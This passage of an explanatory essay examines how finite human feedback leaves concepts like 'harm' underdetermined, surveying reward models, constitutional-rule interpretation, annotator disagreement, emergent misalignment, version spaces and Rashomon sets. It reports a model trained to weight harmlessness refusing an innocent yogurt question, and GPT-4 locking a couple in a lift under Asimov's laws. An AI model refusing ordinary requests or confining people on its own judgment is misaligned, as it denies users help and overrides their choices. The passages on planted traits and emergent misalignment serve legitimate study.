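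Bhalla and colleagues try to find such traits in advance by searching a preference dataset for concepts that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. They found that training on comparisons from Dolci, a widely used open dataset, made a model easier to trick into unsafe replies. They also planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts for another model. Inoculation, steering the model's internal activity and correcting the reward each reduced the traits substantially. Removing individual words from the training text was less reliable for traits spread across a whole reply. Because the researchers knew which traits they had planted, this test shows that the remedies can work but not that the search would find every trait that matters.

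### A refusal to discuss yogurt

Reward models settle open cases too. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a language model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The harmlessness reward came from a model trained on the harmlessness comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset. When the instructions gave most of the weight to harmlessness, the language model refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model gave these refusals positive scores, while a second harmlessness model that was not used in training gave them negative scores.

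The change of sign proves little by itself, because comparisons don't determine a reward model's zero point. But Lee and colleagues also report that, on HH-RLHF, putting more weight on harmlessness eventually lowered the second model's harmlessness scores. This compares different replies to the same prompts, so any constant added to a prompt's scores cancels out, and the two models must rank the replies differently.

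A likely explanation is that people usually compare replies for harmlessness when the request is dangerous. A refusal then beats a dangerous answer under both "refusals are harmless" and "refusing a dangerous request is harmless", and the two rules disagree only on innocent requests. Consistent with this, the problem did not appear on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts. However, the second reward model may have learned from different feedback, so the yogurt case isn't clear evidence of two generalisations from the same data. Reward models trained on identical data can also differ, which is why people train ensembles of them.

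### Written rules and panels of interpreters

Developers also describe harm in words. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model uses written principles to criticise and compare replies, and its judgements become training data. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could read "minimize harm" narrowly, as physical harm only, or broadly, as including emotional and reputational harm. The mocking post is harmful only on the broad reading. If the model switches between readings, the training data it produces will contain both verdicts.

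In one demonstration, GPT-4 had to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A passenger told the model about a deadly outbreak and an order to stay indoors. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, the model applied the law against harm and locked them in the lift. It later applied the same law to let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm.

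To measure such disagreement, He and colleagues asked a panel of interpreters whether a reply obeys a rule and computed the *entropy* of their verdicts:

$$H=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

where p(y) is the share of the panel that gives verdict y. For yes/no verdicts, the entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the panel splits evenly. In a panel of five, one dissenter gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. Entropy doesn't show which verdict won or which interpreters dissented, so a 3–2 vote for "harmful" and a 3–2 vote for "harmless" have the same value.

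The panel consisted of five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and tested them on 1,000 real conversations with chatbots. For 20 of the rules, the panel was split on more than half of the conversations. It was split on more than 85% for a rule about universal equality and another about desiring only humanity's benefit.

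The researchers also tested how the models read a rule without instructions on how to read it. Each model judged the same replies after being told to read the rule narrowly, after being told to read it broadly, and with neither instruction. Where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which one matched the verdict given without instructions. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but not on every rule. Broad readings dominated for a rule about existential risks to humanity, while most models narrowly read a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism. A developer who knew only a model's average tendency could therefore misjudge how it would apply a particular rule.

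For the five rules with the most disagreement, the researchers tried 12 interpretive instructions modelled on the principles judges use to read statutes. On the full test set of 5,000 conversations, which included the first 1,000, the panel's entropy for each rule was highest or nearly highest when it had no instruction. Many instructions helped with a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

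Restricting the permitted readings can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it can't because fewer readings remain. If nine of ten readings allow a reply and one forbids it, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If a designer keeps only the reading that forbids the reply and one that allows it, the entropy rises to 1 bit. The experiment supports interpretive guidance better than this argument does.

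Developers can also rewrite the rules. In this test, one model played all 12 interpreters, each following a different instruction. A second model proposed new wordings and learned to prefer those that reduced the interpreters' disagreement. In one version, it also received a penalty for changing too much of the text. The table shows the average entropy on 5,000 conversations that the researchers had not used for the revision.

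| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, family, property and similar interests | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
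| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who reviewed these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. A reply about pasta does not oppose torture, so interpreters can reasonably disagree about whether it obeys the original rule, but it clearly obeys the revised one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making the rules easier to satisfy. A rule that no reply could break would have an entropy of zero because interpreters would always agree, but it would be useless. He and colleagues acknowledge that interpreters can apply a rule more consistently without matching what its author intended.

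### Finding out why annotators disagree

Low entropy is a sensible goal only if the disagreement comes from unclear wording. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement between annotators, the people or models who label examples. *Policy ambiguity* means the wording of a safety policy allows several readings. For example, a ban on offensive language doesn't settle whether a lesson may quote it. *Value pluralism* means annotators hold different views about what is harmful. *Operational failure* means an annotator misunderstood the task or did it wrongly.

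Operational failure is a fifth reason a case can stay open. Suppose a user asks for help tampering with the ladder and the chatbot refuses. An annotator who should judge only the reply might label the refusal unsafe because the request was dangerous. Better annotator training would fix this mistake, but a clearer definition of harm would not. Ambiguity and pluralism are often hard to separate. For example, a developer who clarifies the instruction to "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" has to choose one understanding of those values over another.

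One could ask annotators to explain their labels, but this adds work, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's rule from the labels alone. They used GPT-4o to extract safety-related words and phrases from BeaverTails, merged similar ones and arrived at 483 concepts, such as ammunition. For every text, a separate program marks which concepts are present, about ten on average. An *annotator policy model* then predicts one annotator's label from these marks. One version uses the formula

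$$P(\text{unsafe})=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{j=1}^{483}w_j c_j\Big),\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if concept j is present and 0 otherwise, and b and the weights $w_j$ come from the annotator's labels. Since no weight is negative, a concept can only make a text look less safe. Another version learns rules of the form "unsafe if these concepts occur together, or if those do".

Every annotator's model uses the same concepts, so comparing the weights can show what two annotators treat differently. When language models produced the labels, the annotator models predicted them with over 80% accuracy. They also recovered differences that the researchers had deliberately introduced between annotators. Applied to human ratings of conversations in the DICES dataset, they revealed misread instructions and systematic differences in priorities between demographic groups, which a majority vote would have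 hidden.

An annotator policy model is itself a generalisation from finite feedback. If every text that mentions guns also mentions ammunition, the labels can't show which concept influenced the annotator, so the fitting method determines how much weight each one gets. Oesterling and colleagues partly address this by editing texts and checking whether the models predict how the annotator's label changes. Such edits can separate concepts that always occur together in the original data, but they can't reveal the influence of a concept that is missing from the list of 483.

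### Ambiguity collapse

When a model applies a word like "harm" to millions of replies, it gives each reply one verdict. If the word has several legitimate readings, the model may settle on one without anyone having to argue for it, and the users affected may never learn that another was possible. This loss has been called *ambiguity collapse*. A majority vote has a similar effect when it turns a 60–40 split into a single training label.

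He and colleagues explain that lawmakers sometimes leave a word open so that people with different aims can support the same law, or so that the law can adapt to unforeseen situations. Courts then settle particular cases within a system of precedent and appeal, and records of how the law came about can help them. A training process based on written principles has no comparable record and no court of appeal.

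A chatbot must answer the request for stunt advice or refuse it, and a human moderator would face the same choice. The argument is therefore a weak objection to giving definite verdicts. It is a stronger objection to discarding the alternatives, because a developer who keeps no record of them can't explain the choice or reconsider it later. Rewriting a rule also removes readings, but people can see the new wording and object to it.

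### Does pretraining supply the missing information?

The counting arguments start from all rules that fit the labels, but a language model is more likely to learn some of them than others. During *pretraining* it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of which reflects how people think about injury, consent, jokes and emergencies. One might therefore expect a few labels to be enough to identify a concept the model already has, leaving little open. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, that a system could predict people's verdicts, has a similar basis.

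Much of this is true. Inoculation needs only a short instruction because the model has already learned the concepts of Spanish and capital letters. A learner without such concepts could divide the cases in countless meaningless ways. For 36 of the 56 constitutional rules, all five judges agreed in at least half of the conversations.

Pretraining acts as an inductive bias that narrows the choice of rule, but it can favour the wrong one. Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment was more influential than narrow misalignment in the pretraining distribution, so pretraining apparently made the unwanted generalisation easier.

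Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training settings that would lead a model to something other than the general solution. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They then looked for runs that had both a lower loss and better general behaviour than another run. Any such advantage shrank as they asked more test questions. They tried only one model and one dataset in this experiment, but the result suggests that the preference for the general solution is fairly stable.

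Pretraining only partly determines the outcome. Across individual questions, the pretrained models' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3 with their scores after fine-tuning. The models' internal activity before fine-tuning explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in the later scores. Zhang and colleagues note that the pattern of misalignment differs between datasets more than it would if the earlier model decided everything. The researchers also fine-tuned models on answers from a chemistry forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. Part of the effect may therefore be that further training erodes a model's earlier safety training.

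The format of the examples also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice and unusual tastes as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model's replies tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training examples, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Much of the spread was therefore predictable before training. However, the harmfulness scores came from a language model whose ratings had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human ratings.

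Li and colleagues use these results to challenge the idea that every such dataset activates the same general form of misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different datasets shared one internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets with similar formats. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made its misalignment worse.

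In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad replies differed in length. When the lengths matched, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. These findings count against the idea that any harmful dataset switches on a single, robust concept of evil. They don't support the pretraining objection either, since they show that format and length can influence how a model generalises.

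The five judges had each learned from a vast amount of text, yet for two rules the panel still failed to agree on more than 85% of conversations. These were open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, and more capable ones might agree more often. But models trained on much the same text could share a mistaken reading, so their agreement wouldn't show that the reading matched what the author meant. Where raters disagree, as many did in *PluriHarms*, someone also has to choose whose verdict to follow.

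Pretraining may nevertheless make it easier to record the alternatives. Soligo and colleagues showed that one model could represent both the narrow and the general rule, and Tan and colleagues used one sentence to change which trait a model learned. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps only the solution it reaches, but a method that kept both rules could show that they disagree on questions outside medicine. A person could then say which rule was intended.

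## Version spaces, which keep every rule that fits the labels

A *version space* is the set of all rules in a fixed class that agree with every label seen so far. Keeping the whole set is the most direct way to avoid silently discarding alternatives. A version space is the simplest kind of candidate set, because whether a rule belongs depends only on the class and the labels. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) presented an algorithm that finds every rule in the version space and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

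### Candidate elimination

The full list of rules can be very long, so Mitchell's algorithm, *candidate elimination*, stores only its edges. One rule is more general than another if it classifies as harmful everything the other does, and something else besides. The *specific boundary* S holds the most specific rules that fit the labels, and the *general boundary* G holds the most general ones. As the slides for Mitchell's textbook put it, every member of the version space lies between the two:

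$$VS=\{h\in H:\ s\le h\le g \text{ for some } s\in S \text{ and } g\in G\}$$

Here H is the class of rules, and s ≤ h means that h is at least as general as s. At the start, S contains the rule that nothing is harmful and G the rule that everything is. When a rater labels a case harmful, the algorithm does the following:

1. It deletes from G every rule that classifies the case as harmless.
2. It replaces each rule in S that classifies the case as harmless with the smallest extensions that cover it, keeping only those that still lie below some rule in G.
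3. It deletes from S any rule that is more general than another rule in S.

A "harmless" label has the mirror-image effect. The algorithm deletes from S every rule that classifies the case as harmful, and narrows the rules in G just enough to exclude it. In the harm example, with all 16 rules allowed, the boundaries move like this:

| Label | Specific boundary S | General boundary G | Rules left |
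|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Nothing is harmful | Everything is harmful | 16 |
| Ladder: harmful | I-and-N | Everything is harmful | 8 |
| Recipe: harmless | I-and-N | I-or-N | 4 |
| Stunt: harmful | I | I-or-N | 2 |
| Post: harmless | I | I | 1 |

If the rater had labelled the stunt harmless, G would have become N and S would have stayed at I-and-N, which also leaves two rules. The algorithm doesn't need to reprocess old labels, because the boundaries already contain everything those labels imply about the rules.

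A smaller class can have several rules on one boundary. Suppose the designers allow only rules that list the features a harmful case must have, which excludes I-or-N. After the ladder and the recipe, S is still I-and-N, but G contains both I and N, since neither is more general than the other. A "harmful" label on the stunt would then settle the post too, as it did when the designers allowed only I and N. artint.info's *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* calls the effect of choosing a class *language bias*. Candidate elimination has no other bias, so examining the class is enough to find out what decided an unlabelled case.

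### Answering only where the rules agree

A learner can adopt a verdict when every rule in the version space agrees on it, and abstain in the disagreement region. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) proves that a learner following this policy never gives a wrong verdict, provided that the true rule is in the class and every label is correct. Correct labels never eliminate the true rule from the version space, so a unanimous verdict always matches the true rule's.

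No other learner with this guarantee can answer more cases. If a learner gave a verdict in the disagreement region, some rule that fits all the labels would contradict it, and that rule might be the true one. This test differs from abstaining when a single model has low confidence, as many systems do. A model that has settled on rule I may be certain about the stunt even though half of the fitting rules disagree with it. Another common method abstains near a model's decision boundary, and El-Yaniv and Wiener improved it by making it answer whenever all the fitting rules agree.

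The guarantee is older than the 2010 paper. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) traces it to Rivest and Sloan, who studied learners that may answer "I don't know" but must never be wrong. A learner that always answers "I don't know" meets this requirement, so the interesting quantity is *coverage*, the share of cases that get a verdict. For a finite class F, a set of possible cases X and m randomly drawn labelled cases, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability at least 1 − δ

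$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;1-\frac{1}{m}\Big[(\ln 2)\,\min\{|F|,|X|\}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big]$$

The harm example has 16 rules and four cases, so 100 random labels give at least 94% coverage with 95% probability. This bound assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, but the guarantee against errors does not. If users start sending new kinds of requests, the learner may abstain much more often, but its verdicts remain correct as long as the true rule is in the class and the labels are clean.

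A learner that avoids every error may have to abstain often. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 labels, the bound allows it to abstain on up to 7% of cases. An ordinary learner that picks any fitting rule and always answers would be wrong on at most about 0.1% of cases, because its bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that their bound can't be much better in general. Suppose each rule classifies exactly one case as harmful, a different case for each rule. Each "harmless" label then eliminates only one rule, and the remaining rules still disagree on every unlabelled case.

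### Abstention in high dimensions

Many classifiers use a *linear* rule, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and labels the case "harmful" if the sum passes a threshold. There are infinitely many such rules, so the bound above doesn't apply. With d features, linear rules can produce every possible labelling of d + 1 cases, unless the cases all lie in one plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. After d labels or fewer, some rules that fit the labels therefore classify a new case as harmful and others classify it as harmless, so a learner that must never be wrong abstains. If a system represents each text by 4,096 numbers, the first 4,096 labels normally don't determine the label of any new text.

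More labels may not help either. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example with only two features, where the cases lie on two arcs that curve towards each other and the true rule is a line between them. All the fitting lines agree on a region whose corners are labelled cases. Because the region's sides are straight and the arcs are curved, the region touches the arcs only at single points, and a random new case has zero probability of falling on one of them. The learner therefore abstains on every new case, no matter how many labels it has.

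They obtain a better result when the cases come from a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clouds of points. The share of abstentions is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{(\log m)^{d^2}}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{\delta^{(d+3)/2}}$$

This bound tends to zero as m grows, which El-Yaniv and Wiener take as a strong sign that the method could be useful in practice. But the exponent d² makes the bound useless for more than a few features. If we ignore the constant and the factor with δ, the bound for ten features doesn't stay below 1 until there are about 10²⁸¹ labels. The actual abstention rate could be much lower than the bound, but the theorem gives no reason to expect many verdicts in a space with thousands of dimensions.

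### The disagreement coefficient

The learner may abstain often even when every rule in the version space is nearly right, because the rules can be wrong about different cases. The *disagreement coefficient*, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures how much these small errors add up. Let B(h\*, r) be the set of rules that differ from the true rule h\* on at most a share r of cases, and let DIS be the disagreement region of such a set. The coefficient is

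$$\theta=\sup_{r>0}\frac{\Pr[x\in \mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*,r))]}{r}$$

If every remaining rule is wrong on at most 1% of cases and θ is 5, the rules together disagree on at most 5% of cases. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) calculates θ for a rule with a single threshold, such as "harmful if the injury is more severe than z", when severity is uniformly distributed. Rules within r of the true threshold disagree only on severities between z − r and z + r, so θ is 2. For linear rules through the centre of a sphere, with cases spread evenly over its surface, θ is between (π/4)√d and π√d, where d is the number of features. With 100 features, θ is between about 8 and 31, so rules that are each 99% accurate might disagree on almost a third of cases.

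*The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) gives a simple worst case, with a true rule and n others, each wrong about a different one of n equally common cases. If n is 100, every rule is at least 99% accurate, but in every case one rule disagrees with the rest. For harm, this could happen if each candidate rule made one exception that the others did not. A designer would then learn very little from knowing that all the candidates were 99% accurate.

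### Wrong labels and missing rules

Both assumptions behind the guarantee can easily fail. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, the true rule has a 5% chance of remaining after 300 labels. Candidate elimination never restores a rule it has removed, even if all later labels are correct.

Sometimes the set becomes empty, which at least shows that something is wrong. This always happens when two raters give opposite labels to the same case, since no rule can agree with both. Pairs of annotators in *DisaBench* often disagreed in this way, so a version space built from all their labels would be empty. In the smaller class without I-or-N, the set also becomes empty if raters label both the stunt and the post harmful, because no rule in that class fits those labels, even though they may be accurate.

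An error that leaves the set non-empty is more dangerous. Suppose the true rule is I, and a rater mistakenly labels the stunt harmless. With all 16 rules allowed, N and I-and-N survive. When another rater correctly labels the post harmless, only I-and-N is left, and the learner will label every such stunt harmless with no sign of uncertainty. A large class makes such errors harder to notice, because it contains a rule that fits almost any set of mistaken labels. A small class is more likely to become empty, which reveals the error, but it is also more likely to exclude the true rule from the start.

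*Agnostic Selective Classification*, a later paper by the same two researchers, El-Yaniv and Wiener, relaxes both assumptions. It shows that, under a condition on the learning problem, a learner that can abstain can match the best rule in the class on the cases it answers. The share of cases it abstains on shrinks as labels accumulate and is proportional to the disagreement coefficient. This guarantee is weaker than perfection, because the best rule in the class may still be wrong. The method also has to find the rule with the fewest errors on noisy labels, which can be computationally very hard.

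### When the rules are too numerous to list

Storing boundaries instead of rules doesn't always save space. Suppose each rule is a list of features, and a case counts as harmful if it has all of them. There are 40 possible features, arranged in 20 pairs. Raters label a case with all 40 features as harmful and 20 other cases as harmless, each lacking only the two features of a different pair. To exclude those 20 cases, a rule must require at least one feature from each pair. The most general rules require exactly one from each, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. The general boundary therefore contains more than a million rules after 21 labels, and each further pair, with one more harmless case lacking it, doubles that number.

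A learner can often work without the boundaries. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a "lazy" test for a single new case. The learner adds the case to the feedback, first with the label "harmful" and then with "harmless", and each time checks whether any rule in the class fits all the labels. If some rule fits with each label, the case is in the disagreement region. For the stunt, rule I fits with "harmful" and rule N fits with "harmless", so the learner abstains. For linear rules, each check only has to determine whether a flat surface can separate the two groups of labelled cases, and fast programs exist for that. The learner gives the same answers as if it had stored the whole version space, but a person can't inspect the surviving rules because the program never lists them.

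Neural networks are harder to handle because their behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, and nobody can list all the settings that fit a dataset. The lazy test would require proof that no setting fits the added label, but failing to find one by training doesn't prove that none exists. A large network can often fit arbitrary labels, which would leave almost every new case open. Requiring a perfect fit is also a poor way to select rules when some labels are wrong.

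### Rashomon sets

The usual relaxation keeps every model that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one. If L(h) is the average loss of model h on the data and ĥ is the best model in the class H, the *Rashomon set* is

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)=\{h\in H:\ L(h)\le L(\hat h)+\varepsilon\}$$

The name "Rashomon set" comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the name into machine learning in 2001. The Rashomon set is the version space when the loss counts wrong verdicts, the best model makes no errors, and ε = 0. Researchers call it *predictive multiplicity* when models in the set give different verdicts on the same case.

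Suppose the feedback in the harm example now contains 100 labels. Raters judge 40 cases like the ladder, all harmful, and 40 like the recipe, all harmless. Of 12 stunts they label nine harmful, and of eight posts they label five harmful. No rule fits all these labels, so the version space is empty. The Rashomon set depends on ε:

| Rule | Errors | Smallest ε that admits it | Cases left open at that ε |
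|---|---|---|---|
| I-or-N | 6% | 0 | None |
| I | 8% | 0.02 | Post |
| N | 12% | 0.06 | Stunt and post |
| I-and-N | 14% | 0.08 | Stunt and post |

A designer who chooses ε = 0.01 will find no open cases, while one who chooses 0.06 will find two in the same data.

For some kinds of model, researchers can find the whole set of good models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) gives the examples of small decision trees, which a program can list in full, and linear models, where the weights of the good models form an ellipsoid around the best fit. For neural networks, researchers have to train a sample of good models instead. A case is open if any two models in the sample disagree on it, but it may also be open when they all agree, because a model outside the sample may disagree.

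### How much good models disagree

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied predictions of whether people released from prisons in Catalonia would return. They used records of 17,542 releases and simple scoring rules with whole-number weights. Their search produced 78 models within one percentage point of the best loss it had found. On average, pairs of these models gave the same prediction for 91% of people in the test data, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. The weights varied a lot between models, so very different scoring rules often gave the same prediction.

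This is far more agreement than accuracy alone guarantees. If r of K models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Total disagreement is highest when the errors are spread evenly over people, and Singh and Castillo use this to derive a lower limit on agreement. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of their basic scoring models on the test data, the limit is about 54%. The real models agreed more because they tended to be wrong about the same people. Most of their disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

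The 91% comes from only part of the Rashomon set, because the search kept models with small differences in error rates between demographic groups and required that rehabilitation never raise a person's predicted risk. Singh and Castillo suggest that these conditions may explain some of the agreement, since earlier studies that selected models by accuracy alone often found much more disagreement. A similar principle eliminated nothing in the harm example, but it can exclude more when there are 43 features. A complete search could have lowered the share of people on whom every model agreed, but could not have raised it.

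Models can also agree and be wrong. On the test data, the basic scoring models were right about 65% of the time, so many of their unanimous predictions must have been wrong. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) make the same point about language models fine-tuned for classification in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. They send a case to a human expert if the models' average prediction is close to the threshold or changes easily when the input changes slightly. Using several models instead of one substantially reduced the number of errors that escaped review, with a moderate increase in the experts' work. But this test misses cases where all the models confidently make the same mistake.

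### Choosing ε

Sampling error is one sensible basis for ε. If two models disagree on 5% of cases, the difference between their error rates on 1,000 labelled cases has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A gap of one point could easily be chance, so it would be little reason to discard the model that did worse. More labels would justify a smaller ε.

This reasoning works for missing data but not for disputes between people. With 100,000 labels in the same proportions as above, it would be clear that I-or-N makes fewer errors than I, and a suitably small ε would exclude I. Yet three-eighths of the labels on posts would still be "harmless". The larger dataset shows more reliably which rule matches the most labels, so a Rashomon set with a statistical ε would stop recording the minority's view.

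Because the loss is an average, a small ε can also admit models that are badly wrong about rare cases. Suppose 50 of 10,000 labels concern medical emergencies, and every rater agrees about them. Getting all 50 wrong adds only half a percentage point to a model's error rate, so the model may still enter the set at ε = 0.01. The set would then show disagreement about emergencies even though the raters agreed, whereas a version space would exclude the model after the model's first wrong prediction.

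Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, offer a definition that can prevent this. They reviewed 80 papers and found that most formal work judged models only by their loss. Their definition uses several measures of performance, each with its own threshold, and counts two models as equivalent only if they are close on all of them. A designer could then set a separate and much stricter limit for emergencies, but would need to know in advance which rare cases matter and to justify several thresholds instead of one.

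Haghighat and colleagues instead try to remove the disagreement between good models. They take pairs that disagree, find which model does worse on held-out labels in the disputed region, and correct its predictions. This often brings the measured disagreement close to zero while accuracy stays competitive. It makes sense for a loan or a diagnosis, where one outcome is correct and the person affected wants a consistent decision. For a concept like harm, it deletes the record of different generalisations that the Rashomon set was meant to provide. Another of their methods reverses training labels that contradict the good models' strong average prediction, so it treats a rater's judgement as an error if she sees a harm that hardly any model predicts.

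## Sets of utility functions for incomplete preferences

A version space contains yes/no rules, but feedback about preferences often consists of comparisons between two options. A learner can handle comparisons similarly by keeping a set of *utility functions*, which assign higher numbers to preferred options. The set contains every utility function in a chosen class that ranks the compared options as the person did.

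### A range of weights

Suppose a designer scores a chatbot's replies from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, h, and for caution, c, and assumes that a rater's utility is a weighted average of the two:

$$u_w(h,c)=w\,h+(1-w)\,c,\qquad 0\le w\le 1$$

The only unknown is the weight w. The rater prefers a reply with scores (8,2) to one with (3,5), so 8w + 2(1−w) ≥ 3w + 5(1−w), which simplifies to w ≥ 0.375. She also prefers (4,7) to (9,1), which gives w ≤ 6/11, or about 0.545. Every weight between these limits fits both comparisons. The table applies these weights to two new pairs.

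| New pair | First utility minus second | Range over the fitting weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7,6) and (8,3) | 3 − 4w | 0.82 to 1.5 | (7,6) is better at every weight |
| (6,4) and (5,5) | 2w − 1 | −0.25 to 0.09 | Open: (6,4) is better only if w > 0.5 |

The rater's two comparisons determine how the replies (7,6) and (8,3) rank against each other, although she never saw either one. The scores alone would not have been enough, because each reply is better in one respect.

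### The multi-utility representation

Economists use the same idea to describe preferences that don't rank every pair. Let U be a set of utility functions, and let p and q be lotteries, which give each outcome x a probability. In a *multi-utility representation*, p is at least as good as q if and only if every utility in the set agrees:

$$p\succsim q\iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x)\ge\sum_x q(x)\,u(x)\quad\text{for every }u\in U$$

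John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical theory of expected utility uses a single utility function, so it needs the *completeness* axiom, which requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, note that von Neumann and Morgenstern thought this idealisation "very dubious". Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that drops the axiom.

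Shapley and Baucells in 1998 and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in 2004 gave the modern theorem, which Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) state in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*. With finitely many outcomes, a preference has a multi-utility representation if and only if it satisfies four axioms:

- *Reflexivity*: every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
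- *Independence*: A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance of B, and otherwise C.
- *Continuity*: small changes in probabilities can't abruptly reverse a preference. For example, if B with any added chance of A, however small, is better than C, then B itself is at least as good as C.

If the preference is also complete, one utility function is enough. Independence is plausible for chances but not for every kind of mixture. McCarthy and colleagues point out that few people's tastes satisfy it for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar. They also show that the condition given as an example under continuity is sufficient when the space of lotteries has countable dimension, but not in general for larger spaces.

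Different sets can represent the same preference. In the weight example, the two end weights yield the same preference between every pair of options as the whole interval, because the difference between two options' utilities changes linearly with w. But with three options, the end weights can miss one that is best at a weight between them. Among (7,3), (3,7) and (5.05, 5.05), the last is best at w = 0.5 but at neither end.

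A single utility function can respect all the preferences in the set, but it can't record which pairs are open. *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020) describes *Richter–Peleg* utilities, which give a higher number to whichever option is strictly better. The utility with w = 0.46 does this in the example, but it also puts (5,5) above (6,4), and its numbers don't show that other weights that also fit the preferences reverse this order.

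### Incomparability and indifference

Two options are *indifferent* if they have equal value under every utility in the set. They are *incomparable* if the first has a higher value under one utility and the second has a higher value under another. In the example, the rater is indifferent between a guaranteed (5,5) and an even chance of (4,4) or (6,6), since both are worth 5 at every weight. The replies (6,4) and (5,5) are incomparable.

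A small improvement distinguishes indifference from incomparability. If someone is indifferent between two options, adding 0.1 to both scores of one makes it better. But raising (6,4) to (6.1, 4.1) doesn't make it better than (5,5) at every weight. That would take an increase of 0.25 in both scores. Making (5,5) better than (6,4) at every weight would take an increase of 0.09 in both scores of (5,5).

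Treating incomparable options as equal would produce contradictions. If (6, 4) equalled (5, 5), and (5, 5) equalled (6.1, 4.1), then (6, 4) would equal (6.1, 4.1), a reply that is better in both respects.

### Necessary and possible preferences

*Robust ordinal regression* applies sets of utilities to practical decisions. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, ask a person to compare a few familiar options and then keep every additive value function that fits:

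$$U(a)=\sum_i u_i\big(g_i(a)\big)$$

Here $g_i(a)$ is the score of option a on criterion i, and $u_i$ is a curve that turns the score into value. The curve may have any shape as long as a higher score never lowers the value. Option a is *necessarily* at least as good as b if every fitting function ranks it at least as high, and *possibly* at least as good if at least one does.

Each comparison is a linear constraint on the heights of the curves. If the person strictly prefers c to d, the constraint is U(c) ≥ U(d) + ε for some small positive ε. A *linear programme*, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, can then check a new pair:

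$$d(a,b)=\min\,[U(a)-U(b)],\qquad D(a,b)=\max\,[U(a)-U(b)]$$

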